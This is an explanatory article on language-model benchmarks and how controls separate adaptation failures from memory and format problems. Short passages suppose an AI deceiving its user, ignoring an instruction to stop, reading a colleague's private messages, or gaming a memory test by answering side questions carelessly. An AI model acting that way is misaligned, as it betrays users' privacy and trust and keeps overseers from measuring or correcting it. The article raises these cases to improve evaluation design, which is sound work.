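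| The solved examples are misleading | 2 | Decide whether a bet was wise after seeing how it turned out | Judging by the result |

Grouping tasks by the cause of failure shows their range better than grouping them by topic. The four tasks in which models did an easier task instead of the one they were given included trivia with the word "not" added and rounding numbers. Their topics seem unrelated, but the proposed explanation for all four is that a mid-sized model has learned the easier task and does it confidently, while a very small model can do neither and guesses.

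The explanations for these failures are still hypotheses. In the task with John's pet, the correct answer to every question was "Yes". Models tended to score close to 100% or 0%, which could mean that larger models had learned a logical error that people make, or just that they were biased toward answering "No" to this type of question. A version in which the correct answer was sometimes "No" would help to distinguish the two.

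In the betting task, called hindsight neglect, the prompt began with 10 solved examples in which somebody either took a good bet and won or took a bad bet and lost. In the final question, David won despite having a 94% chance of losing $50 and only a 6% chance of winning $5. His expected loss was $46.70 (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5), so taking the bet was a mistake. But a model could have learned from the examples to approve any bet that won.

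The smallest models scored near chance, while larger ones could detect the misleading pattern and scored below chance. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites this reversal as an example of how some abilities remained hard to predict. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models, so size may not have been the only reason for the improvement.

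GPT-4 overcame some of the failures but not others. It did well on the task with John's pet, but poorly on one that asked it to finish a famous quotation in an unexpected way. Its results differed even among tasks with the same proposed cause of failure. Among those where a model may do something easier than what was asked, GPT-4 did well at choosing useful new information but had mixed results at breaking a repeated pattern. Either the failures had partly different causes, or the same weakness was easier to overcome in some tasks.

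The Prize asked for only one pattern, so it missed every failure that lessens steadily as models grow, which includes most of BIG-bench. But it produced a small set of failures with possible explanations that researchers can test. No submission won the larger prizes, partly because none gave strong enough evidence of serious real-world consequences.

### Long tasks and tools

Both collections consist mostly of short problems, but an AI system that works for hours can fail in ways that short problems don't reveal. It may stray from its goal, repeat a step that has already failed, or build on an early mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time scores 99% on single-step questions, but if its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰).

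Benchmarks in general share this weakness. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. According to Kearns, the public leaderboard that supplied the BIG-bench Hard scores closed in March 2025, partly because none of its six benchmarks tested how well models act as agents.

Tests of tool use have a similar problem. OpenAI's framework can run existing evals on a model with tools, but most of those evals score only the final answer. An agent that deletes an important file while looking something up is still marked correct if its answer is right. To detect the deletion, an eval would have to record what happened to the files, which usually takes the kind of custom code that OpenAI didn't accept from the public.

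### Languages other than English

BIG-bench includes several languages, and its proverb tasks test cultural knowledge that a direct translation might lose. However, a few tasks in a language can't show how well a model works in it. For example, a score on one Kannada task is little evidence of whether a model gives good medical advice in Kannada. Researchers have sometimes left out the non-English tasks, as the Gopher team did, so an average score may cover only English.

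OpenAI used a different method for GPT-4. Because many benchmarks exist only in English, it machine-translated MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. GPT-4 beat the best previous English score in 24 of the 26 languages OpenAI tested. Asking the same questions in each language makes it easier to tell a language problem from a lack of knowledge, if the translations are good. But the two methods find different failures, because translated questions keep their original subjects and would include a line of Tang poetry only if the English version did.

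### Harmful behaviour

BIG-bench has tasks on social bias and ethics, but Kearns notes that the BIG-bench Hard tasks do not assess safety. A developer who reports only the BIG-bench Hard score therefore provides no information about harmful behaviour.

The bias tasks compare a model's responses to prompts that differ only in the group a person belongs to. For example, a test might measure whether a model rates a boy as more likely than a girl to become a good doctor. Such comparisons can reveal a prejudice that affects many answers. The bias tasks don't test whether the model would help somebody commit fraud, deceive its user or ignore an instruction to stop.

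Questions about ethics have a further limitation, because a model can answer them correctly and still act differently. It might answer that reading a colleague's private messages is wrong, then read them when it has access to an email account and a difficult assignment. To find that failure, a test has to put the model in a realistic situation where it can do something harmful, and record what it does.

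## Which tasks test whether a model can adapt, and what do they show?

A few tasks in BIG-bench and OpenAI Evals test whether a model can adjust when the rules or context change. OpenAI released at least two of the most relevant evals without scores, so the tasks are more useful as ways to measure adaptation than as evidence of how well models adapt.

An adaptability failure occurs when the rules, format or context change and a model doesn't apply an ability it has, or doesn't learn a new one from the prompt. For example, a model that adds well but makes mistakes when the plus sign is given a new meaning has failed to adapt, whereas a model that gets sums wrong in any form lacks the ability to add.

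The tasks involve three kinds of change, and each needs its own comparison:

| What changes | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar rule | "+" now means "add the numbers, then add 1" | The same sums under the ordinary rule |
| The context around a task | Unrelated questions interrupt a memory test | The same memory test without interruptions |
| What the model has to learn | The prompt includes a short grammar of a language the model doesn't know | The same questions without the grammar |

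One task can involve more than one kind of change. If a prompt shows the new meaning of "+" only through solved examples, the model has to learn the new rule and drop the old one.

### Why a low score isn't enough

Suppose two models both score 60% on sums with the new plus sign. On a leaderboard they would look the same, but their scores on ordinary sums could be very different:

| | Ordinary sums | Modified sums |
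|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 62% | 60% |

Model A can add but loses 35 percentage points when the rule changes, which suggests a failure to adapt. Model B loses only two points. It handles the new rule about as well as it handles arithmetic in general, and its real weakness is arithmetic, so training it on unusual rules would not address that weakness.

The ordinary sums are the control condition, the familiar version of a task that researchers run to isolate the effect of a change. A rough way to measure that effect is to divide the modified score by the ordinary one. Model A keeps 63% of its performance (60/95) and Model B keeps 97% (60/62).

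A good control differs from the modified task only in the rule. Our plus-sign example doesn't quite meet this standard, because the modified sum takes two additions and the ordinary sum takes one. A second control could use ordinary notation for both steps, such as "25 + 13 + 1". If Model A scores 94% on these sums, the extra step doesn't explain its drop on the modified task. If it scores 65%, the extra step explains most of the drop, and the new rule may have little effect.

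The wrong answers are also informative. Under the new rule, 25 + 13 is 39. A model that answers 38 probably used the ordinary rule, while one that answers 47 probably added incorrectly. Exact-match scoring gives both answers zero, so somebody has to read them to tell the two failures apart. This is easiest if each modified question is paired with an ordinary one that uses the same numbers, because the researcher can then find the sums that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other.

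A control task doesn't help when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that gets 3% on ordinary sums and 2% on modified ones is too poor at arithmetic for the new rule to lower its score much. Scores of 100% on both show only that the model can adapt at this level of difficulty.

When the model has to learn something new, the comparison works in reverse, and a gain indicates success. If a model answers 10% of questions about an unfamiliar language correctly without a grammar in the prompt and 55% with one, it has made good use of the grammar. Scores of 10% and 12% suggest that it hasn't, and scores of 52% and 55% suggest that the language was already somewhat familiar.

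### Modified arithmetic

BIG-bench's modified arithmetic task changes familiar calculations in roughly the way described above. Ye and colleagues note that BIG-bench's organisers rated the task highly for "breakthroughness", meaning that scores rose suddenly as models got larger.

It is tempting to conclude that models become able to follow new rules once they reach a certain size. But the score depends on at least two abilities, because the model has to do the sum and apply the change. Suppose the chance of getting the sum right rises from 10% to 50% to 90% across three sizes of model, and so does the chance of applying the new rule. If the two are independent, the score is their product:

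| Model | Adds correctly | Applies the new rule | Score on modified sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Large | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Both abilities improve by the same amount at each step, but most of the rise in the score comes at the end. The curve would look even more sudden for tasks that combine more abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar argument about answers with several tokens, but here the score combines different abilities.

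The control condition would help here too. Dividing each modified score by the same model's score on ordinary sums gives 10%, 50% and 90%, which is the steady improvement in following the rule. If the ratio still jumped, that would be better evidence that adaptation itself improved suddenly. The task's breakthroughness rating doesn't include that comparison, so it isn't enough to determine whether this happened.

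Ye and colleagues' network predicted performance on this task well from related runs, but they expect that a jump would still be hard to predict from a task's description or questions alone. Someone who invents a new rule therefore can't easily tell in advance which models will be able to apply it.

These results are for models from 2022 and earlier. Modified arithmetic is probably a worse test of adaptation now, because its rules have been public for years and may no longer be new to a model. One remedy would be to generate a different rule for each run, so that "+" means "add, then subtract 3" in one run and "add, then double the result" in another.

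### Chess with altered rules

OpenAI's eval Can't Do That Anymore tests whether a model can adapt to changed chess rules. Chess suits this test because a model will have been trained on a huge number of games played under the ordinary rules, so it must overcome a strong tendency to follow them.

Suppose a new rule makes bishops move like knights. A bishop on its starting square, c1, could go to b3 or d3 but not along the diagonal to e3. A model that moves it to e3 has made a normal chess move that the new rule forbids.

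The natural measure is the share of illegal moves under each set of rules. If the model plays illegal moves 2% of the time in ordinary chess and 30% of the time in the altered game, it is probably failing to adapt. If the figures are 25% and 30%, its main problem is keeping track of the board.

The overall rate can be misleading, though, because a model could seem to have learned the rule just by leaving its bishops where they are. A more reliable test would use positions where the model would move a bishop in ordinary chess, then check what it does after the rule changes.

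*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) distinguishes between whether chess models follow the rules in unfamiliar situations and whether they adapt their strategy. An ordinary bishop stays on squares of one colour all game, but one that moves like a knight changes colour with every move. A model could learn to move this piece legally and still misjudge which squares it can attack or defend.

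### Interruptions during a memory test

*Already Said That* is an OpenAI eval that tests whether unrelated questions disrupt a simple task. The model gets one word at a time and must identify whether that word has appeared before. On about a third of turns, it gets a distractor question instead, which it should answer before returning to the words.

In a short demonstration in the instructions, the right answer is "no" the first time the word "hello" appears and "yes" the second time. In the version without distractors, the demonstration continues with a question about the capital of Italy, followed by the word "italy" as part of the main task. The correct answer is still "no", because words in the side questions don't count. The model has to remember both the word and where it appeared.

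The dataset has 500 samples, each with 100 words drawn at random from WordNet, a database of English words. The code uses 250 of them by default. A run lasts up to 100 turns. When the main task comes up, the word is equally likely to be new or repeated. The run ends at the model's first mistake on the main task, but a wrong answer to a distractor question doesn't end it.

The distractors come from four other evals in the registry. Judging by their names, the tasks are deciding which of two things is heavier, working with the first letters of words, interpreting ambiguous sentences, and sorting words in reverse order. The test has a separate version for each set of distractors, plus a fifth version without distractors as the control.

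The main score is the number of turns the model completes before it fails. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" has a 1/2 chance of failing on each main-task word. These words appear on 2/3 of turns, so the model has a 1/3 chance of failing on any given turn and completes two turns on average.

A model that is right 99% of the time on the main task has a 1/150 chance of failing on each turn (2/3 × 1/100). Its chance of completing all 100 turns is (149/150)¹⁰⁰, or about 51%.

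The control isn't directly comparable, because the model has to judge a word on every turn and so has more opportunities to fail. The guesser completes only one turn on average. Here are the chances of completing all 100 turns if the distractors have no effect on accuracy:

| Accuracy on each main-task word | With distractors | Without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94% | 90% |
| 99% | 51% | 37% |
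| 95% | 3% | 0.6% |

A model that ignored the distractors completely would therefore appear to do better with them. Suppose a model averages 40 turns without distractors and 60 turns with them, of which 20 are side questions. It seems to have improved, but it judged 40 words in each version.

Counting words instead of turns only partly solves the problem, because a perfect model would reach the 100-turn limit after about 67 words with distractors and 100 without. The fairest comparison is the error rate per word, which is the number of runs that end in a mistake divided by the total main-task words. If the model fails once every 100 words in the control and once every 30 with distractors, the interruptions are probably the cause.

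### What the token counts suggest

OpenAI published no scores with this eval's design, but it did publish rough estimates of how many tokens each version uses. These give some indirect evidence, because a run that ends early uses fewer tokens. The figures for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, answering without written reasoning, are:

| Version | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
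| No distractors | 27.6 million | 120,000 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 27.8 million | 110,000 |
| First letters | 19.9 million | 80,000 |
| Which is heavier | 18.0 million | 80,000 |
| Words in reverse order | 10.7 million | 120,000 |

The version about weights is the easiest to interpret because its side questions take a yes-or-no answer, like the main task, so each turn should produce about the same amount of output. Output was a third lower than in the control, which suggests that runs were about a third shorter. If the side questions had no effect, runs should have been at least as long as in the control. GPT-4 Turbo therefore probably made more mistakes per word when questions about weights interrupted it.

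The version with words in reverse order suggests the same thing. Its output isn't comparable, because the answers are lists of words. But the model received far fewer input tokens than in the control even though the questions were longer, so the runs must have ended sooner. Ambiguous sentences seem to have made much less difference. Perhaps sorting a list is more disruptive because the model writes out many words and then has to keep them separate from those in the main task.

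This is weaker evidence than a published score would be. The estimates are approximate, and shorter runs don't necessarily mean that the model forgot words. It has to put every answer in square brackets after the word "answer", and a main-task reply in any other format also ends the run. A model might fail because it copied the style of a side question, which would still be a failure to cope with a change of context, but not a failure of memory.

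The older GPT-3.5 Turbo shows no such clear pattern. It used more input tokens with the first-letters questions than with no distractors. Without distractors, it produced only about 20,000 output tokens, a sixth of GPT-4 Turbo's total, so it probably failed much earlier even then. If so, its main weakness is the memory task itself.

The eval's other measures can provide better evidence. It reports how often the model mistakes a new word for an old one and how often it fails to recognise a repeat. If distractors mostly increase the first kind of error, the model may be confusing words from the side questions with words from the main task. An increase in the second kind suggests forgetting.

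The code also has an "adversarial" setting, on by default, that lets the main task use words from the side questions and from the model's own replies. A researcher could switch it off to see whether interruptions cause trouble even when they don't introduce misleading words.

The eval reports accuracy on the distractor questions separately. This matters because a model could protect its main score by answering those questions carelessly, so lasting 100 turns does not show that it handled both tasks well.

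Better prompting can greatly increase the number of tokens used in a test like this. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned before each answer, the control used 398 million tokens, about 14 times as many as without reasoning. Most of these were input tokens, because the model receives the whole conversation again on every turn.

### Faulty tools

Another OpenAI eval, Bugged Tools, tests whether a model detects that a tool is faulty. Calculators and search programs are normally reliable, so the model has to recognise when its usual approach of relying on them no longer works.

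Suppose a model has a tool that reverses text. The tool correctly turns "planet" into "tenalp" but turns "garden" into "nedra", dropping the final "g". A model that passes on the second output without comment has failed to check the tool, although it may be able to reverse the word itself.

The model may also be unable to spot the error, so this test needs a control as well. A researcher could show the model "garden" and "nedra" without mentioning a tool and ask whether one is the reverse of the other. If the model spots the error there but misses it when it comes from a tool, it relies too much on the tool. If it misses the error both times, it cannot check whether a word has been reversed correctly.

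The tools should work in some of the runs, or a model could get full marks by reporting every tool as faulty. Suppose 10 of 100 tools are faulty, and a model reports 20 as faulty, including nine of the 10. It has found 90% of the faults, but 11 of its 20 reports are false alarms. Someone relying on that model would soon ignore its warnings.

The prompt also affects what the task measures. A model that knows a tool may be broken can check every result, so the task mainly tests care. Without a warning, the model has to suspect a fault on its own, as it would in ordinary use. Comparing the two conditions would show whether the model can't detect faults or just doesn't look for them.

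### Learning from trial and error

The evals in the rest of this group give the model something new to learn. *Add In-Context RL eval*, which OpenAI merged into the repository in March 2024, tests whether a model can learn from rewards during a conversation. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts what it does. This process normally changes a model's parameters, but here they stay fixed, and the model has to learn from the record of its earlier actions in the prompt.

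There are four small environments. In one, the model must cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into a trap. In another, it must cross a larger grid beside a cliff. The other two are like slot machines, one with two arms and one with ten, and the arms pay out at different rates. At each step, the model gets its latest observation and reward, and its total reward so far. It can take up to 200 steps in each environment. If it falls off the cliff, for example, it starts again and can use what it has learned.

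The two-armed machine is the simplest to analyse. One arm gives 1 point 80% of the time, and the other gives 1 point 20% of the time. Over 200 steps, a player who picks at random should earn about 100 points, and one who always picks the better arm should earn about 160. A player who tries each arm five times and then sticks with the better one would usually earn about 157, so finding the better arm loses only about 3 points. A model that finishes near 100 has apparently learned nothing from its rewards.

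A score near 160 is harder to interpret because the first arm is always the better one in this environment. A model that habitually chose the first option would get an excellent score without learning anything. Swapping the arms would expose this habit. Swapping them halfway through a run would also expose it, and would test whether the model can abandon something it has just learned. The ten-armed machine is better at exposing the habit because it sets its payout rates at random.

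The trap grid uses its default map, a standard teaching example in reinforcement learning, so a model that recognises it might recall a safe route instead of finding one. A new map with the same rules would be a good control for memorisation.

OpenAI included two simple programs for comparison. One chooses actions at random, which shows how well a player does without learning. The other uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is in each position and updates the estimate after every reward. A model that does better than random choice but learns more slowly than Q-learning is using its rewards inefficiently.

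The eval's main measure is the average reward per episode, where an episode is one attempt at the environment. This average can hide the learning that the test is supposed to detect. A model that fails its first ten attempts and succeeds at the next ten has learned something, but it gets the same average as a model that succeeds at random on half of its attempts. Comparing early attempts with late ones would distinguish the two models.

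The documentation estimates that a run uses 4.2 million tokens on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21.9 million on GPT-4 Turbo, but it gives no scores. A run also stops when the conversation becomes too long for the model, so a model that can read longer texts gets more chances to learn. The difference in tokens therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4 Turbo learned better.

### Hidden functions and an unfamiliar language

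Function Deduction, another eval by OpenAI's team, is closer to a scientific experiment. The model must work out a hidden mathematical function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. If an input of 2 gives 7 and an input of 3 gives 12, the function might be x² + 3 or 5x − 3. An input of 4 would distinguish them, since the first gives 19 and the second gives 17. A good player chooses inputs that rule out as many possibilities as it can.

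One of the people who worked on this eval recalled informally that GPT-4 solved roughly half of the standard problems within 20 turns, while o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, solved about 99%. The same person could solve about 95% with a limit of five minutes per problem. On a harder version that gives the player less feedback, o1-preview reportedly also solved about 99%.

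The figures come from memory, so they are approximate, but a difference of that size is probably real. The difference doesn't show what improved. GPT-4 may have chosen uninformative inputs, failed to see the pattern in good ones, or made mistakes in the arithmetic. A researcher could check the arithmetic by giving the model the function and asking it to compute the outputs, and check the choice of inputs by having one model choose them and another deduce the function.

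Skill Acquisition tests whether a model can learn to use an unfamiliar language. Unlike in the small environments, a lucky habit won't work, because producing correct sentences requires thousands of words and many rules. But the model may be able to copy answers from its reference material. If the material contains "The woman sees the river" with a translation, the model can answer a question about that sentence by finding it. "The river sees the woman" would be a better test, because the model has to work out how the language marks who is doing the seeing.

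The test also needs to include the same questions without the reference material, since the model may have seen the language during training. Even if the model scores higher with the material, it may have looked up a few nouns instead of learning any grammar. Scoring vocabulary and grammar questions separately would help show which it did.

### Why OpenAI's own team wrote most of these tests

Most of these evals came from OpenAI's team and its collaborators rather than the public, and the same few people worked on several of them. Giulio Starace did most of the work on the word-memory test, with guidance from Steven Adler, Andrei Alexandru, James Aung and Chan Jun Shern. Aung did most of the work on the reinforcement-learning test, while Chan reviewed the code and Adler managed the wider project. Sherburn, a contractor for OpenAI's Policy Team, was the second author of Bugged Tools and helped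 to write another eval that OpenAI never published, so the registry doesn't include everything the company's own researchers built.

The ban on custom code from outside contributors probably explains much of this, since a test of adaptation often needs such code to respond to what the model does. The reinforcement-learning test, for example, added 1,477 lines across 16 files, including new code for running it, so an outside contributor couldn't have got it into the registry.

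Contributors could still have written simpler tests of adaptation with data files alone. For example, a file could contain 50 ordinary sums and the same 50 sums with a new meaning for "+", and Match could score both. But OpenAI didn't ask for a familiar version of a task, so contributors had little reason to write the ordinary sums.

*Tracking the evolution of LLM capabilities for Belarusian with OpenAI Evals*, by Poritski, Volchek and colleagues, tests recent models on eight Belarusian language tasks that contributors added in 2023, using both the original questions and newly written ones. Models had improved a lot overall, but unevenly. Some tasks were almost saturated, while on others the models were still only slightly better than trivial baselines.

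This is good evidence of progress but less informative about adaptation. For instance, Poritski and colleagues found that models still had trouble converting modern Belarusian spelling into the classical system. A model may fail because it doesn't know the classical rules, or it may know them but keep reverting to the more common modern spelling. To find out which, a researcher could first ask the model to state the rules, then put the correct rules in the prompt and have it convert the same words again.

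## What do tests designed around new rules and new material find?

Researchers outside the two collections have built tests that require a model to use unfamiliar rules or learn from new material. Models scored very low on some of these tests at first, but scores later improved. On one test, the best score rose from below 1% to 100% in under eight months of 2026. The tests also show how easily people can mistake a memory or formatting problem for a failure to adapt.

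### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, provided a model for later work by pairing familiar tasks with altered ones, which they called counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. The sum 25 + 17 is 42 in ordinary arithmetic but 43 in base 9, because 5 and 7 make twelve, which is one nine with three left over. The method is the same except that carrying happens at nine instead of ten.

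The ordinary sums were the control. Wu and colleagues also asked each model a simpler question, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9, to check whether it understood the altered rule. If a model passes that check and can do ordinary sums but fails at base-9 addition, it probably has trouble applying the new rule.

GPT-4 and the other models often got altered tasks right, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10, but they did consistently worse than on the familiar versions. This is good evidence that their skills depended partly on familiar conditions. The results don't fully explain the drop, since a model might slip back into base 10 or might have had little practice in base 9. The models are from 2023, so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest.

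### Learning from a long document

Later tests have often required models to learn much more than one rule. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released CL-bench in February 2026 with 500 "contexts", each a body of material that models were unlikely to know. A context might contain the laws and court precedents of an invented country, the manual for a new product, or the data from an experiment. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks about this material and 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, for judging the answers. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare.

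The experts invented some of the material, altered real facts and definitions, and drew on obscure or very recent sources. The altered material most resembles base-9 arithmetic, because the model has to override something it learned in training.

The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Without the provided material, the success rate fell below 1%, so models that solved tasks had almost certainly learned from that material.

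That comparison is a useful control, but to explain the failures, the researchers would also need equally long and demanding tasks about familiar material, such as real laws.

Strict scoring could account for many of the failures. A model has to satisfy every rubric to solve a task, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model had an independent 92% chance of satisfying each of 17 rubrics, it would satisfy all 17 only 24% of the time (0.92¹⁷). A model can therefore learn most of what it needs and still get a very low score.

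In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery using a company's software documentation. The user demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. The model noticed that the documentation contained no such command and refused to use it. However, its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and didn't specify the drone or the destination. Its response satisfied two of the four rubrics and got no credit for the task.

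Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could contain several. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of these answers ignored part of the context, 60% to 66% misapplied part of it, and 33% to 46% broke formatting instructions. Stronger models tended to ignore the context less often, but they misapplied it about as often as weaker ones.

Long inputs may have contributed too. All the models did worse as inputs got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. But longer documents may also come with harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

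Scores also depended heavily on what a model had to do with the material. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying an explicit regulation, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, which required weighing evidence and judging complicated situations. The hardest category, with an average score of 11.8%, included working out laws from data and reasoning about simulated environments.

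GPT-5.1 also graded all the answers, including its own. Two other models agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time, and so did people who checked 100 answers. The agreement is fairly good, but even a small share of grading errors matters when the best score is 24%.

Developers have released much stronger models since February, so these scores are poor evidence of what the best models can do now. But newer models don't always do better on these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of them, 5.6 percentage points less than GPT-5.1.

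### Playing chess through an unusual interface

Formatting and procedural errors can decide the result even when the rules are familiar. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues had language models play ordinary chess using three actions. A model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move in a notation such as "e7e5". Each turn began a new conversation with no record of earlier moves.

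A model lost the game if it failed to choose a valid action in three attempts, or if it went through ten rounds of conversation without making a move. Its opponent picked legal moves at random, so even a weak human player should win easily. Each model played 30 games, with these average results:

| Result against a random opponent | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
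| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by not following the instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Most of the models' defeats came from mishandling the interface, and almost none came from being outplayed by the random player. Wins and losses alone would have made the models look much worse at chess than they were, though they weren't good at it. GPT-4o, for example, avoided instruction errors but drew 90% of its games because it rarely checkmated the random player.

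LLM Chess uses the standard rules of chess, so it can't show whether a model can learn new ones, but it does include controls for the format. When Kolasani and colleagues gave o4-mini the board and the legal moves automatically, so it only had to choose a move, its score rose by more than 20 percentage points. Writing the board in a standard one-line notation raised its score by more than 15 points, to 95%. Grok 3 Mini's score hardly changed with the notation, so not all models have trouble with an unfamiliar board format.

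OpenAI's altered-chess eval could have the same problem, because a model may apply the new rule correctly but write the move in the wrong notation. Researchers should therefore count notation errors separately.

The best model, o3 on its medium setting, won all 30 games against the random player. On its low setting, it earned an Elo rating of about 758 against a chess engine. Higher Elo ratings mean stronger players, and a human master has about 2,000. The study tested no model stronger than o3, so the results don't show how often the models of late 2026 make these instruction errors.

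### Practising a board game

People often play a new game badly at first and improve with practice. To find out whether models do the same, the research group Epoch AI had them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game uses cards and requires little spatial reasoning, so the models' poor vision shouldn't be a major obstacle. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and has 21 possible objectives.

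Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models showed no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs, even though they could read the rulebook and take notes, and were told that only their last few playthroughs would count. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started better.

Much of the trouble came from fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and can play for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round, so they could play for fewer than eight rounds, compared with about five for random play.

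The models also rarely tried different decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice as many objectives as the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained far below the expert's 20. So the models had trouble both writing useful advice for themselves and following good advice from others. A more detailed guide later produced a larger improvement.

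These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, notes that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the best. The human players also had ten attempts, and the top score was 21 out of 21.

A model could still get a higher final score by playing better from the start, so Epoch AI added a control. In the main run, a model gets eight practice playthroughs before two scored ones, while in the control it gets only the two scored ones. Epoch AI then compares the better scored playthrough from each run. If a model completes 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it, the gain from practice is three objectives.

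In July, this difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. So models had become better at learning the game as well as at playing it from the start. The measure may slightly understate learning, because a model in the control run can still apply what it learns in its first playthrough to its second.

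GPT-6 Astra's high score came partly from a card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI called this a legitimate strategy but banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a model could find one trick. The new version is probably a better test of general play, but it leaves out an impressive example of a model finding a new strategy.

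Memory is the main alternative explanation for a poor score. A full run is too long for a model to keep word for word, so software periodically compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a shorter version. Compacting sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. The timing of compaction could therefore affect a score as much as all the practice did.

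An outside auditor, Generality Labs, criticised the setup for this reason. It found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers managing notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a test of learning on the job, but a model that could learn the game with better notes might fail because it keeps poor ones.

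### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by not explaining the rules at all. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 as the third in a series of tests of how well AI systems solve unfamiliar problems. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of actions it can take, but no description of the objects or the goal. It has to try the actions to find out what they do.

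A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public took the human tests. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

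When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model.

GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar difference for newer models:

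| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter.

Comparing the two harnesses is a good test of how much memory matters, because the model and the games stay the same. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% on its low reasoning setting to 62.7% on its maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with reasoning turned off. Many of its failures in the standard harness therefore came from losing track of what it had already worked out, rather than from failing to understand the games.

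OpenAI had found the same kind of problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score. ARC Prize had preferred a simple harness because it makes weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. Both harnesses are useful, but a low score in the simple one doesn't prove that a model can't learn new rules.

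ARC-AGI-3 has no control condition in which the model is told the rules. With such a condition, researchers could distinguish a model that never worked out what a button did from one that knew but planned badly. The human baseline doesn't separate these failures, because it compares the model with people rather than with its own performance on a game whose rules it knows.

GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it worked out many of the rules. ARC Prize found that the model invented a shorthand for each game, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the position of the control that rotated an object. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and far fewer than it would have needed by trying moves at random.

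Smaller models have made much less progress. ARC Prize's results include 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.81% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Doing well on the older, non-interactive puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can explore a new game.

Better software can also help here. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access. The system tested ideas about each game in short bursts of actions, then recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files it could read later. The developers didn't train the model on the test games.

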